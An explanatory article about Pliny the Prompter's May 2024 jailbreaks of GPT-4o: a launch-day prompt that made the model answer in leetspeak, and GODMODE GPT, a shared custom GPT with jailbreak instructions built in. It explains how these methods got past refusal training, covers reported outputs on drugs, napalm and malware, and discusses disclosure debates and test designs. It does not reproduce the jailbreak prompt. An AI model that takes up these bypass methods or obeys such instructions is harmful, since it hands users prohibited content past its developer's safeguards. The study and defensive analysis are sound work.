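# The GODMODE jailbreak of GPT-4o in May 2024: leetspeak and a shared custom GPT

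## Background: GPT-4o, refusals, custom GPTs and leetspeak

The GODMODE jailbreak was a pair of public attacks in May 2024 on the safeguards of GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Within hours of GPT-4o's launch on 13 May, the attacker, known as Pliny the Prompter, posted a text for people to paste into ChatGPT. The model answered in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. On 29 May, Pliny published GODMODE GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT with a jailbreak built in, and OpenAI took it down within hours.

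### GPT-4o and its release

The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni". OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes the model as a single neural network that could take in any mix of text, audio, images and video and produce text, audio and images. ChatGPT's older voice mode had used three models in sequence. One turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. The new model matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, but it ran faster and cost developers half as much.

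On 13 May, OpenAI released GPT-4o with text and image input and text output. It had also demonstrated new audio and video features but held them back for later. That day's jailbreak was therefore an attack on ordinary typed chat.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* reported that more than a hundred million people used ChatGPT each week. Plus and Team subscribers began to receive GPT-4o on the day of its release, as did free users, who had a message limit. When free users reached the limit, ChatGPT switched them to the older GPT-3.5. Developers got access through the API, the interface that other software uses to call the model.

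On safety, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the training data and refined the model's behaviour in post-training, the stage after a model's basic training on text. It said that more than 70 outside experts had also red-teamed the model, or probed it for harmful behaviour, with particular attention to risks from the new kinds of input and output. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a fuller account not published until August, reports that more than 100 red teamers worked in 45 languages from early March to late June 2024, so some of the testing took place after the text version was public.

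OpenAI also published a scorecard under its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for judging whether a model could contribute to severe harm. It rated GPT-4o medium on persuasion and low on cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The highest of the four ratings sets the overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated medium overall, the top level at which OpenAI would deploy a model. All four ratings were the same before and after safety mitigations, so by OpenAI's assessment the model was within the deployable range even without its safeguards. The scorecard does not measure how hard those safeguards were to bypass.

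GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT. In January 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, OpenAI announced that it would retire it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers kept it in their custom GPTs until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026).

### Refusal training, classifiers and jailbreaks

A developer can stop a chatbot from giving certain answers in two quite different places: inside the model, or around it.

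Refusal training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. During post-training, the developer shows the model prohibited requests paired with refusals, or scores several candidate replies and rewards the ones that decline. Each round makes the model more likely to refuse similar requests. The trained model tends to refuse, but it does not check requests against a list of banned topics. The same network that produces the refusal could also produce the answer, and which one it produces depends on all the text it is given, including the wording, framing and spelling.

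A classifier is a separate model that reads the user's message, the chatbot's reply, or both, and flags or blocks prohibited content. The developer can replace it without retraining the chatbot, and it can still catch prohibited content when a user has got the chatbot to comply. However, it will miss content written in a form it cannot read.

Suppose a bakery trains its chatbot never to give out the recipe for the house loaf. The chatbot refuses most customers who ask, but one finds a phrasing that gets it to reveal the recipe. That phrasing is a jailbreak. If the bakery had also put a separate classifier on outgoing replies, it could have caught the recipe however the customer asked, provided the recipe appeared in a form the classifier recognised. In its launch post for GPT-4o, OpenAI mentioned new safety systems outside the model only for voice output. It did not describe what, if anything,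 screened text replies.

Researchers often define jailbreaks formally so that they can count successes. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) uses the set *Q* of all prompts a user might send and the set *R* of all responses. The jailbreaking prompts form a subset of *Q*, called *Q*<sub>jb</sub>, and the corresponding responses form a subset of *R*, called *R*<sub>jb</sub>. For each prompt from *Q*<sub>jb</sub>, the system scores 1 if its response falls in *R*<sub>jb</sub> and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the share of 1s across many trials.

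Nearly everything in that scheme depends on what the researcher includes in *R*<sub>jb</sub>. The score is all or nothing, so a wrong or useless answer counts as much as a correct one unless the researcher makes accuracy a condition for inclusion. Ogundoyin and colleagues also use a broader definition than the one used here. Their tests include getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, which a model may never have been trained to refuse.

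### Custom GPTs and the GPT Store

A jailbreak prompt changes only the text that the model reads, not its weights, so the usual refusals return in a new conversation until the user enters the prompt again. Custom GPTs removed the need to re-enter prompts of any kind. In *Introducing GPTs* (2023), published on 6 November, OpenAI pitched them to people who kept lists of carefully written prompts and copied them into ChatGPT by hand. Anyone with a paid plan could now store such instructions in their own version of ChatGPT and share it, without coding. In *Exploring GPTs*, Willison (2023) wrote that his first impression was of "ChatGPT in a trench coat", a wrapper around GPT-4 with some ready-made prompts, but he came to think that the combined features could add up to something more.

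The person who sets up a custom GPT is its builder. Ogundoyin and colleagues divide the builder's work into five parts:

- instructions, which fix the GPT's role, tone and limits;
- knowledge, meaning files that the GPT can consult;
- conversation starters, which are sample prompts for new users;
- capabilities, the tools that OpenAI supplies, such as web search, image generation and running code;
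- actions, which connect the GPT to outside services.

The builder's instructions are the only essential part of a jailbroken GPT because they belong to the system prompt, the text that the model reads before the user types anything. In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues recorded the messages exchanged inside a custom GPT, and they illustrate the sequence with a question about the weather. The system message, which includes the builder's instructions, comes first and sets the GPT's behaviour. The user's question follows. The model then calls a weather service, receives the temperature as structured data, and turns the data into a sentence.

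A builder can use that position to set up a helpful recipe assistant or to try to undermine the model's refusals. Neither involves retraining, and the GPT runs on the same weights as ordinary ChatGPT. Users cannot simply look up what the builder wrote. When Shen and colleagues collected the public data on GPTs, the system prompt field was empty unless the account belonged to the builder. OpenAI also does not let builders read other people's conversations with their GPTs.

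Builders could keep a GPT private, share it with anyone who had the link, or publish it in the GPT Store, OpenAI's public directory. Companies could also restrict a GPT to their own staff. The labels have since changed; OpenAI's *Building and publishing a GPT* now lists "Invite-only", "Anyone with the link" and "GPT Store". A link-only GPT does not appear in the store, but its builder can still reach a large audience by posting the link on social media.

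The GPT Store was due in November 2023 but opened on 10 January 2024, to paying customers only. By then, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, users had made more than 3 million custom GPTs. Many of these never reached the public directory. Shen and colleagues searched it for 10,000 common English words in late March and found 511,479 GPTs.

To list a GPT in the store, a builder had to verify their profile with a name or website and comply with OpenAI's usage policies and brand guidelines. OpenAI announced a new review system with human and automated checks to enforce the policies, and invited users to report GPTs that broke the rules. In November, it had promised to review GPTs for things like fraud, hateful content and adult themes. The January announcement did not specify what the checks covered, whether they took place before or after publication, or whether GPTs shared only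 by link went through the same checks. Later measurements found rule-breaking GPTs in the store.

How many people could have opened GODMODE GPT depends partly on when free users gained access to custom GPTs. On 13 May OpenAI listed custom GPTs and the store among the features it would start bringing to free accounts "over the coming weeks". Free users seem to have gained access on 29 May, the day GODMODE GPT appeared. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT free just got a huge upgrade* reproduces an OpenAI post from that day announcing that all free users could now use GPTs, along with browsing, image input, data analysis and file uploads. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* have no entry for that day, so the post is the best available evidence for the date.

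If free users already had access to custom GPTs when GODMODE GPT went up, anyone signed in to ChatGPT could open it, whereas shortly before only paying subscribers could have. This gives only an upper limit on its audience. Free users could open custom GPTs but not build them, and Tom's Guide reported that they got about ten messages before ChatGPT switched them back to GPT-3.5.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. People with personal accounts can no longer create them, and OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date, with extensions to February 2027 for some organisations.

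### Leetspeak

Leetspeak, also written "leet" or "1337", takes its name from "elite". In its mild form, a writer replaces a few letters with digits that resemble them, so that "bread" becomes "br34d". Heavier forms replace nearly every letter, often with clusters of symbols, making the text unreadable to an untrained reader. *Local Translation Services for Neglected Languages* (2021), a paper on machine translation, divides leetspeak into "lite", "mid" and "hard" forms.

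Leetspeak goes back to the bulletin board systems of the 1980s, which people dialled into by modem to swap messages and files. Dictionary.com's entry *1337* traces the digits and symbols to users who wanted to evade administrators' crackdowns on forbidden content, or sometimes just to be different. *Are you l33t?* (C4r00s0, 2004) presents the same two motives as rival accounts. Some people said leetspeak arose to dodge keyword searches, while others said it was a kind of graffiti in a drab world of text. Both may well be true, but the filter-dodging account is the one that matters for jailbreaks, and the 2021 translation paper suggests that leetspeak may be one of the first adversarial attacks on automated filters.

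Leetspeak gets past a simple keyword filter because the filter compares strings of characters. If "bread" is on its list, the filter looks for those five letters in that order. It misses "br34d", which is a different string but is still easy for a person to read.

The filter's operator can add the new spelling to the list, but many others are possible. If "8" can replace *b*, "3" can replace *e*, and either "4" or "@" can replace *a*, the word already has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 forms. Converting digits back into letters before the comparison helps, but it takes some guesswork, since "1" can stand for *i* or *l* and is sometimes just a number. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) documents players of the online game platform still using symbols and digits to get filtered words through its chat.

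A language model is trained on large amounts of web text, including leetspeak, and unlike a keyword filter, it can often recover the meaning of an altered word from its context. It can also write leetspeak. People had earlier written leetspeak to get past filters, but in the launch-day jailbreak the model wrote the disguised text and a person read it.

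## The prompt posted hours after GPT-4o's launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10:30 am Pacific time on 13 May. Pliny posted the launch-day prompt on X at 2:29 pm, just under four hours later. Both times come from VentureBeat, a technology news site that interviewed Pliny soon afterwards.

### What the prompt did

The launch-day prompt needed no code or special access. VentureBeat called it "relatively simple (if obscure)" because it mixed ordinary instructions with strings of symbols that looked arbitrary. The prompt specified the form of the reply and required the answer to be in leetspeak, an approach that exploits gaps in refusal training. For example, instructions for baking bread might start with "pr3h347 7h3 0v3n" ("preheat the oven").

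VentureBeat reported that the prompt got ChatGPT to write explicit song lyrics and to attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray. Both examples are fairly mild. They show that the model did things it would normally decline to do, but not that it gave anyone a dangerous capability or that the diagnosis was accurate.

They also don't show how often the prompt worked. ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. People who post screenshots of a jailbreak rarely say how many attempts failed. If a prompt works one time in ten, someone who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of at least one success, and the resulting screenshot looks just like one from a prompt that works every time. Even a complete record of a few attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in three tries are compatible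 with a true rate as low as 37%, because a prompt with that rate would still succeed all three times about 5% of the time. The rate can also differ between requests. A prompt that gets explicit lyrics may fail on a subject that the developer trained the model harder to refuse.

A screenshot may also show an answer from a different model than the one claimed, since ChatGPT switched free users to GPT-3.5 when they reached their message limit. A similar question came up in June 2026, when Pliny posted screenshots of what they described as a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but readers could not check either side's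 claims from the images.

The launch-day prompt was easier to check because Pliny had posted its text, so anyone with access to GPT-4o could try it. VentureBeat wrote as though the prompt worked for anyone who pasted it in, but reported no tests of its own and no failures.

### Whether OpenAI fixed it

VentureBeat wrote that people could use the prompt until OpenAI patched it. The article doesn't give the date of the patch, describe what OpenAI changed or include a statement from the company. In an interview in the article, Pliny said that, to their knowledge, none of their jailbreaks had "ever been fully patched". People sometimes told Pliny that a prompt had stopped working, but a few retries or a couple of changed words would make it work again.

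These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Pliny was speaking about their jailbreaks in general and did not mention the launch-day prompt. Also, "patched" can mean that a particular prompt now usually fails, or that the whole method of attack does. Suppose OpenAI had cut the prompt's success rate from 80% per try to 20%. Someone who tried it once would probably conclude that OpenAI had patched it, while five tries would give a 67% chance of at least one success and might suggest that little had changed.

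A before-and-after test could have shown whether OpenAI patched the jailbreak. A researcher would take a fixed list of requests that GPT-4o normally refused, send each one many times with the original prompt and with a set of small rewordings written in advance, and count the successes for each. They would then repeat the test after the supposed patch. If both success rates fell close to zero, OpenAI had fixed the weakness. If only the original prompt stopped working, OpenAI had blocked just that text. If neither rate changed, there was no effective patch, and the people who reported one had probably just had a few unlucky tries. The researcher would also need to know when OpenAI changed its safeguards, to tell a deliberate fix from a side effect of a routine model update.

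Nobody appears to have published such a test, and outsiders can no longer run it on ChatGPT, which has dropped GPT-4o. OpenAI's records from May 2024, if it kept them, would be the best remaining evidence. Without them, it seems reasonable to believe the exact text stopped working reliably at some point, but it is unclear whether close variants did too.

Developers have since reported repairs in more detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. US government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. These details are much better evidence than a bare report of a patch, but the 99% figure covers only the technique in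 Amazon's report, and Anthropic gave no separate figure for reworded versions. The company also wrote that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that ordinary software flaws are generally easier to patch.

### Pliny and the BASI community

Others had posted jailbreaks in public before Pliny. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) described a small but growing community of anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and academics who were testing the limits of chatbots. One of them ran a website where visitors submitted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked.

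Pliny gave the VentureBeat interview by direct message, on condition that they remain pseudonymous. They take their name from the Roman naturalist Pliny the Elder, and later reports also call them Pliny the Liberator. They said they had started jailbreaking language models "about 9 months ago" and had never jailbroken anything before. They earned a living from contract work, including some red teaming.

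Nine months before the interview would be around August 2023, but VentureBeat reports that Pliny had already launched BASI PROMPT1NG, a community for jailbreakers, in May 2023. Pliny may have been estimating.

BASI is a group on Discord, a chat platform. According to Pliny, it began with a handful of Twitter friends who had seen Pliny's early posts. Members challenged one another to extract the hidden instructions of custom GPTs and made up red-teaming games, so Pliny was already familiar with custom GPTs before publishing GODMODE GPT. The group's stated aims range from teaching prompt writing to bringing about a benevolent superintelligence. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the page for a podcast interview from December 2025, gives the group's size as 40,000 members and names another jailbreaker, John V, as a co-founder.

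Pliny said that when they approach a new model, they look at whether it will play a role, how it writes poems and songs, and whether it can translate or encode and decode text. The launch-day prompt relied on this last ability. Pliny said GPT-4o was among the easiest models to jailbreak, and that the hardest were those that accepted only limited kinds of input, such as voice, and those with strict content filters that wiped the whole conversation, as DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot did.

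Their motives were partly personal. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," they told VentureBeat, and each new jailbreak felt like a victory over well-funded teams of researchers. But they also saw jailbreaking as useful work. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* reports that they call themselves a white hat hacker, meaning someone who breaks into systems to expose flaws rather than exploit them.

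In 2024 Pliny said that people connected with AI developers had been in touch and were "quite impressed", and that no provider had banned Pliny, despite plenty of warnings. OpenAI briefly banned them in 2025. Pliny also did not take part in a $30,000 Anthropic bounty, in a dispute that included a demand for the company to open its data. Latent Space reports that BT6, a group of 28 hackers that Pliny leads, similarly turns down work if it cannot release the data.

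### The argument over publishing jailbreaks

Pliny told VentureBeat that they wanted to make people aware of what current AI can do, and to persuade developers that guardrails and content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors". A published prompt is good evidence that a safeguard can fail, because readers can test it themselves. A researcher could instead announce a jailbreak but withhold the prompt. That would warn the public without handing out the attack, but outsiders would have only the researcher's word and perhaps some screenshots. The claim that filters are relatively fruitless is weaker, because two of the systems Pliny found hardest to break had strict ones.

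They also defended jailbreaking as a public service. They argued that responsible red teaming is the best chance of finding and patching harmful weaknesses before they get out of hand, and that people who publish jailbreaks help developers do their job. But developers can learn about a weakness just as well from a private message. Publishing a jailbreak puts pressure on them to act, but it also gives every reader a working attack.

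Pliny also appealed to freedom of information, arguing that jailbreaks unlock humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis that overcautious models withhold. The lyrics and the X-ray are examples, and it is easy to sympathise with an adult who wants either. But someone who posts a general-purpose prompt cannot control what others ask with it. VentureBeat notes that Pliny's earlier jailbreaks had got models to explain how to make an illegal drug.

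Pliny's most speculative reason was that removing the "chains" from AI would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Even someone who shares that worry might doubt that jailbreaks help, since a prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

The main argument against open publication is that people with bad intentions can use a jailbreak before the developer has a fix. For this reason, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post on social media. Both have found serious jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks reflects the same concern. A technique that is already public gets the top score for how easily attackers can obtain it, while one that a trusted reporter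 keeps confidential scores zero.

How much this counts against the launch-day prompt depends on what it let people do. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating, however widely it has spread. If OpenAI's scorecard correctly placed GPT-4o within the deployable range even without its safeguards, posting the prompt created little risk of catastrophe. It could still have helped someone with fraud or harassment, which the ratings did not cover. Such prompts have become more dangerous as models have advanced, so posting one for a 2026 model would be harder to defend.

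Defenders of publication can answer that private ways to report a jailbreak often don't exist or come with unacceptable terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave largely agree. They report that many developers offer no official way to submit a jailbreak, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content bind participants to secrecy indefinitely. When Barton-Cooper emailed a serious jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company in October 2025, the only response was an automated reply. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, although it occasionally runs private campaigns on specific harms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers, faced with a choice between permanent silence and publication, post on X.

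Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to adopt a compromise from computer security called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the developer privately, waits for a limited period while the developer works on a fix, and then publishes. Seven months after GPT-4o's launch, the researcher Dave Kuszmar did this with a different jailbreak of the model. He reported it to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled software flaws since 1988. According to *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), CERT/CC reproduced the attack, notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and went public 45 days later, by which time OpenAI had put a mitigation in place. OpenAI thanked Kuszmar for the disclosure. The case shows that a private report could work for GPT-4o, though Pliny might not have received the same attention in May. VentureBeat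 did not ask whether Pliny had tried to contact OpenAI before posting.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether developers can fix jailbreaks. Pliny defended publication as a way to get weaknesses patched, but said in the same interview that none of their jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. If that is true, publication did not deliver the benefit they claimed for it. But it would also weaken the case for holding back a jailbreak until it is fixed, because the fix might never come. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 supports them, at least for a single reported technique. If they are right, even a short delay before publication would protect people, and Pliny published less than four hours after GPT-4o's launch.

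## GODMODE GPT and its removal

Pliny announced GODMODE GPT on X on 29 May 2024, sixteen days after posting the launch-day prompt. Tom's Hardware reproduced the post, which introduced a custom GPT with "a built-in jailbreak prompt that circumvents most guardrails". Anyone who opened the GPT could start asking questions straight away. The post ended with "Please use responsibly, and enjoy!", according to Kalinga TV's *OpenAI on 'Godmode ChatGPT' Compromising Security of AI Models*.

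Pliny made GODMODE GPT in OpenAI's own custom GPT editor. This did not involve breaking into OpenAI's servers, though news reports called Pliny a hacker.

### The screenshots and Futurism's tests

Pliny's thread included screenshots of GODMODE GPT answering questions that ChatGPT normally refuses. According to reports, the topics included methamphetamine, napalm, malware for Mac computers and hotwiring cars. In one screenshot, the user had disguised the spelling of the question, and the reply began in leetspeak with "Sur3, h3r3 y0u ar3" before giving the prohibited answer.

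Tom's Hardware wrote that Pliny had got GPT-4o to bypass all of its restrictions. Pliny claimed only "most" in a post, and a few screenshots that Pliny chose can't support a stronger claim. Finding out which restrictions still held would have required trying a wide range of prohibited requests while the GPT was online, and there is no sign that anyone did this.

The technology site BGR reports that staff at Futurism, a technology news site, asked GODMODE GPT for help making LSD, an attempt they called "a resounding success", and also got information on hotwiring a car. These are the only outside tests that the press reported. They are better evidence than the screenshots, which could have left out failed attempts or earlier messages, because Futurism's staff got answers in conversations they started themselves.

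The tests were small, however. BGR names two topics and does not report how many requests failed or whether Futurism's staff used ordinary spelling. "Success" also seems to mean only that the chatbot answered, and BGR does not mention anyone with relevant expertise checking the instructions. Its writer thought people could probably find this kind of information online anyway, though it would take longer.

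### The takedown

OpenAI removed GODMODE GPT a few hours after Pliny posted it, according to Tom's Hardware. None of the reports gives a clock time for either event, so the exact interval is unclear. When BGR's writer tried to open the GPT later that week, it no longer worked.

OpenAI told Futurism that it was aware of the GPT and had "taken action due to a violation of our policies". Kalinga TV dates this statement to Thursday, 30 May, which would place the removal between Pliny's post on Wednesday and OpenAI's statement the next day. Kalinga TV is not a careful source, since it misquotes the statement to suggest that the GPT itself took the action. But its date fits Best of AI's *Hacker Releases Jailbroken "Godmode" Version of ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of Futurism's article dated 31 May, which mentions OpenAI's response.

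What led OpenAI to act is less clear. Tom's Hardware wrote that the GPT "drew the ire of OpenAI" after going "moderately viral" on X and after Futurism had reported on it. That order suggests that the publicity caused the takedown. But if Futurism's article included OpenAI's statement from the start, OpenAI must have acted before the article came out, possibly because Futurism's request for comment alerted the company. Futurism may instead have published first and added the statement later.

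Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had not responded to Futurism's requests for comment, but BGR quotes OpenAI's statement to Futurism. A later update to Futurism's article would also explain this contradiction, since Tom's Hardware may have been working from an earlier version. Or OpenAI may have commented on the removal but ignored the separate question about leetspeak that Tom's Hardware was discussing.

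OpenAI did not name the policy in its statement, so it might have objected to the built-in jailbreak, the answers, or both. It also did not say whether it had penalised Pliny's account or changed GPT-4o. BGR's writer was "certain" that OpenAI had taken steps to stop people from building similar GPTs, but offered no evidence.

OpenAI had already shut down at least one popular custom GPT shared by link. Its builder, Blumenthal, made it in January 2024 to answer questions about newly unsealed court documents on Jeffrey Epstein. He told the Daily Dot that he had given it the documents and instructions to be helpful, detailed and opinionated. It quickly went viral, OpenAI's moderators contacted him, and the GPT was offline before he could add the later batches of documents.

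The removal of Blumenthal's GPT, which was not a jailbreak, shows that OpenAI policed GPTs that people reached through a link as well as those they found by browsing. Both GPTs attracted a lot of attention shortly before OpenAI removed them. These two well-known cases are only weak evidence that OpenAI usually relied on publicity to find rule-breaking GPTs, because journalists are unlikely to hear about a GPT that is removed before anyone has noticed it.

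### How GODMODE GPT differed from the launch-day prompt

Pliny released two jailbreaks of GPT-4o in May 2024. They are easy to confuse because both produced leetspeak and accounts of both include the phrase "within hours". Pliny posted the first, a prompt, within hours of GPT-4o's release. The second was GODMODE GPT, which Pliny published later that month and OpenAI removed within hours.

| | Launch-day prompt | GODMODE GPT |
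|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 May 2024 | 29 May 2024 |
| What Pliny shared | The text of the prompt | A custom GPT that people could open from a link |
| Location of the jailbreak | The user's message | The builder's instructions |
| What users had to do | Find the text and paste it into ChatGPT | Open the GPT and ask a question |
| Reported outputs | Explicit lyrics and an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray | Answers about illegal drugs, napalm, malware and hotwiring cars |
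| OpenAI's response | A patch, according to VentureBeat, with no details | Removal of the GPT |

The confusion can also lead people to the wrong text. VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024) covers the launch-day prompt and does not mention GODMODE GPT. Pliny might have reused all or part of that prompt in the custom GPT, but none of the reports establishes this. The launch-day prompt called for leetspeak in the answer, while the GODMODE screenshot shows altered spelling in the question as well.

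Sharing the jailbreak as a custom GPT made it easier to use. Suppose the customer who jailbroke the bakery chatbot from earlier posts the phrasing online. Other customers have to come across the post and paste the text into every new conversation. If the bakery lets customers create their own versions of the chatbot, the first customer can save the phrasing in one and share a link. Everyone else can then open it and type "How do you make the house loaf?" without understanding the trick or even knowing that there is one.

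GODMODE GPT was certainly more convenient than the launch-day prompt, but it is unknown whether it also worked more often. Moving the text into the system prompt could make a jailbreak stronger if the model gives that prompt more weight than a user's message, or it could make no difference to the success rate. A researcher could find out by testing the same text in both positions, but nobody seems to have done this with Pliny's.

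A custom GPT was also much easier for OpenAI to shut down than a posted prompt. Once Pliny had posted the launch-day prompt, anyone could save a copy, and OpenAI could not delete those copies. GODMODE GPT existed only on OpenAI's servers, so when the company removed it, the link stopped working for everyone.

Users of custom GPTs are still in this position as OpenAI retires the feature. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns people with personal accounts that they may lose access to a public GPT because of where its builder created it. If a company's GPT is due for retirement, outside users lose it on the company's schedule, regardless of their own plan.

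VentureBeat compared jailbreaking language models to the iPhone jailbreaking of more than a decade ago, when hobbyists worked around Apple's restrictions soon after each new release. The comparison fits the pace of events but works less well for GODMODE GPT. Jailbreaking an iPhone changes the software on a device the user owns, whereas GODMODE GPT's users had only a link and any answers they had saved on their own computers.

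BGR's writer suggested two ways to make a jailbreak last longer. One was to keep the custom GPT private, which makes OpenAI less likely to notice it but prevents anyone else from using it. The other was to run an open-source model on one's own computer, where OpenAI has no control. That takes more effort than opening a link, and in May 2024 it meant giving up GPT-4o, because OpenAI had not released its weights.

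Users of the launch-day prompt could reword it themselves if it stopped working, but users of GODMODE GPT depended on Pliny for repairs because they could not edit the builder's instructions. Pliny could have updated those instructions once for everyone using the same link, though the takedown came too soon for this to matter much.

OpenAI was in a better position than outsiders to study the jailbreak. BGR's writer expected the company to have at least some of Pliny's instructions, and it must have had all of them, at least while the GPT was online, because its servers supplied them to the model in each conversation. OpenAI could have tested them on GPT-4o and used them to improve its refusal training, but it did not say in its statement whether it had.

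Removing GODMODE GPT also did not fix the weakness it exploited. Anyone who had the instructions could paste them into an ordinary chat or another custom GPT. To prevent this, OpenAI would have needed to detect similar instructions when builders saved them, or train GPT-4o to refuse prohibited requests even when given such instructions. Researchers later found other jailbroken GPTs in the store, though these may have worked differently.

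### Whether leetspeak was responsible

Most of the press coverage treated leetspeak as the likely cause of the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware wrote that the GPT "seems to work using" leetspeak, and Best of AI summarised Futurism's view that Pliny appeared to have used it to get past the guardrails, though exactly how was unclear. Tom's Hardware also said it was possible that Pliny just enjoys leetspeak and "broke the barriers some other way". OpenAI could probably have confirmed the cause, but no answer from the company has appeared in print.

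GODMODE GPT may have relied on leetspeak. The question and the answer in the screenshot both used altered spelling, and Pliny had required leetspeak in the launch-day prompt two weeks earlier. Because that method had worked, Pliny had good reason to use it again.

But Pliny also used leetspeak where there was no safeguard to get past, as in the name of their Discord community, BASI PROMPT1NG. The "1" there is purely stylistic, and the leetspeak in GODMODE GPT could have been too. The screenshots show the jailbreak working with leetspeak, but not whether it would have worked without it.

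If leetspeak did help, it might have made the question look unlike the examples GPT-4o had learned to refuse. Asking for an answer in leetspeak might also have made a refusal less likely, because the model's refusal training may have included few answers in that form. Or the model might have been willing to answer in ordinary English, and leetspeak only got the reply past a separate classifier.

A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a researcher has a set of jailbreak instructions that sometimes gets the bakery's chatbot to reveal its recipe. The researcher would keep the rest of the instructions the same and test four combinations, each many times:

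- an ordinary question with an ordinary answer;
- an ordinary question with a leetspeak answer;
- a leetspeak question with an ordinary answer;
- a leetspeak question with a leetspeak answer.

If the chatbot revealed the recipe equally often in all four conditions, leetspeak would have had no effect. If it did so mainly when the question was in leetspeak, the jailbreak would depend on disguising the question. If the answer's spelling made the difference, the researcher would still need to look at the chatbot's replies before any filtering, to see whether it had refused to write answers in ordinary spelling or a classifier had blocked them.

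The results might also show that leetspeak helps mainly in combination. For example, the chatbot might reveal the recipe in 5% of conversations with an ordinary question and answer, 10% when either one was in leetspeak, and 60% when both were. Someone who tested only the disguised question would wrongly conclude that leetspeak added little to the full jailbreak. Leetspeak might also combine with the other instructions, doing nothing on its own but making a role-playing prompt much more effective.

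The published accounts of Futurism's tests do not mention how its staff spelled their requests, so it is unclear whether users had to disguise theirs. If the staff typed in ordinary English and still got answers, no disguise was needed. That would fit Pliny's description of the GPT as "out-of-the-box", since people would not have had to learn a special way of typing.

Nobody can test GODMODE GPT now. Researchers have measured the effect of leetspeak on other models and with other prompts. Their results give some idea of how plausible the press's explanation is, but they can't show which part of Pliny's instructions made the jailbreak work.

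### The instructions, the GPT Store and the number of users

The press reports do not include the built-in instructions, and there seems to be no authenticated copy. Pliny could have published them after the takedown, and other people had a few hours to extract them. Members of Pliny's Discord community had practised this on other custom GPTs. But a text posted online as the GODMODE instructions may not be genuine, because anyone can write a jailbreak and call it GODMODE, and a chatbot asked to repeat its instructions may omit or invent parts.

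An extracted text would probably be accurate if several people had asked the GPT for its instructions in separate conversations and received the same wording each time, since a model inventing its answer is unlikely to produce the same long passage repeatedly. Confirmation from Pliny or OpenAI would be better evidence. Without such evidence, analyses of the "GODMODE prompt" may be about the launch-day prompt or an imitation.

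It is also uncertain whether Pliny listed GODMODE GPT in the GPT Store. BGR's writer wrote that Pliny must have known it would not last long "in the GPT Store", but did not describe a store page or finding the GPT through a search, and may have been using the store's name loosely for custom GPTs. Pliny's announcement on X does not settle the question either, because people could open a GPT from a direct link whether or not it was in the store.

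Whether GODMODE GPT was in the store affects what can be learned from the case about OpenAI's review system. If it was, a GPT whose announcement used the word "jailbreak" got into OpenAI's public directory, at least for a few hours. If Pliny shared it only by link, the case is not evidence of how well OpenAI screened store listings. An archived store page or a search result from 29 May would be good evidence that Pliny had listed it. BGR's remark is the only support for a listing in the English-language coverage described here, so it is safer to describe GODMODE GPT as publicly shared and leave open whether it was in the store.

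No reliable figure exists for how many people used GODMODE GPT. "Moderately viral" describes the attention it received on X, and many people who saw the post would not have opened the GPT. Some of those who did may have arrived after the takedown or asked only harmless questions. A count of conversations would be more useful than a count of views, but it would still include refusals and repeat visits. Only OpenAI could have examined the conversations to learn how many people got answers that ChatGPT would normally have refused, since it did not let builders read other people's chats. OpenAI has not published a figure.

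## Experiments on leetspeak and other encodings

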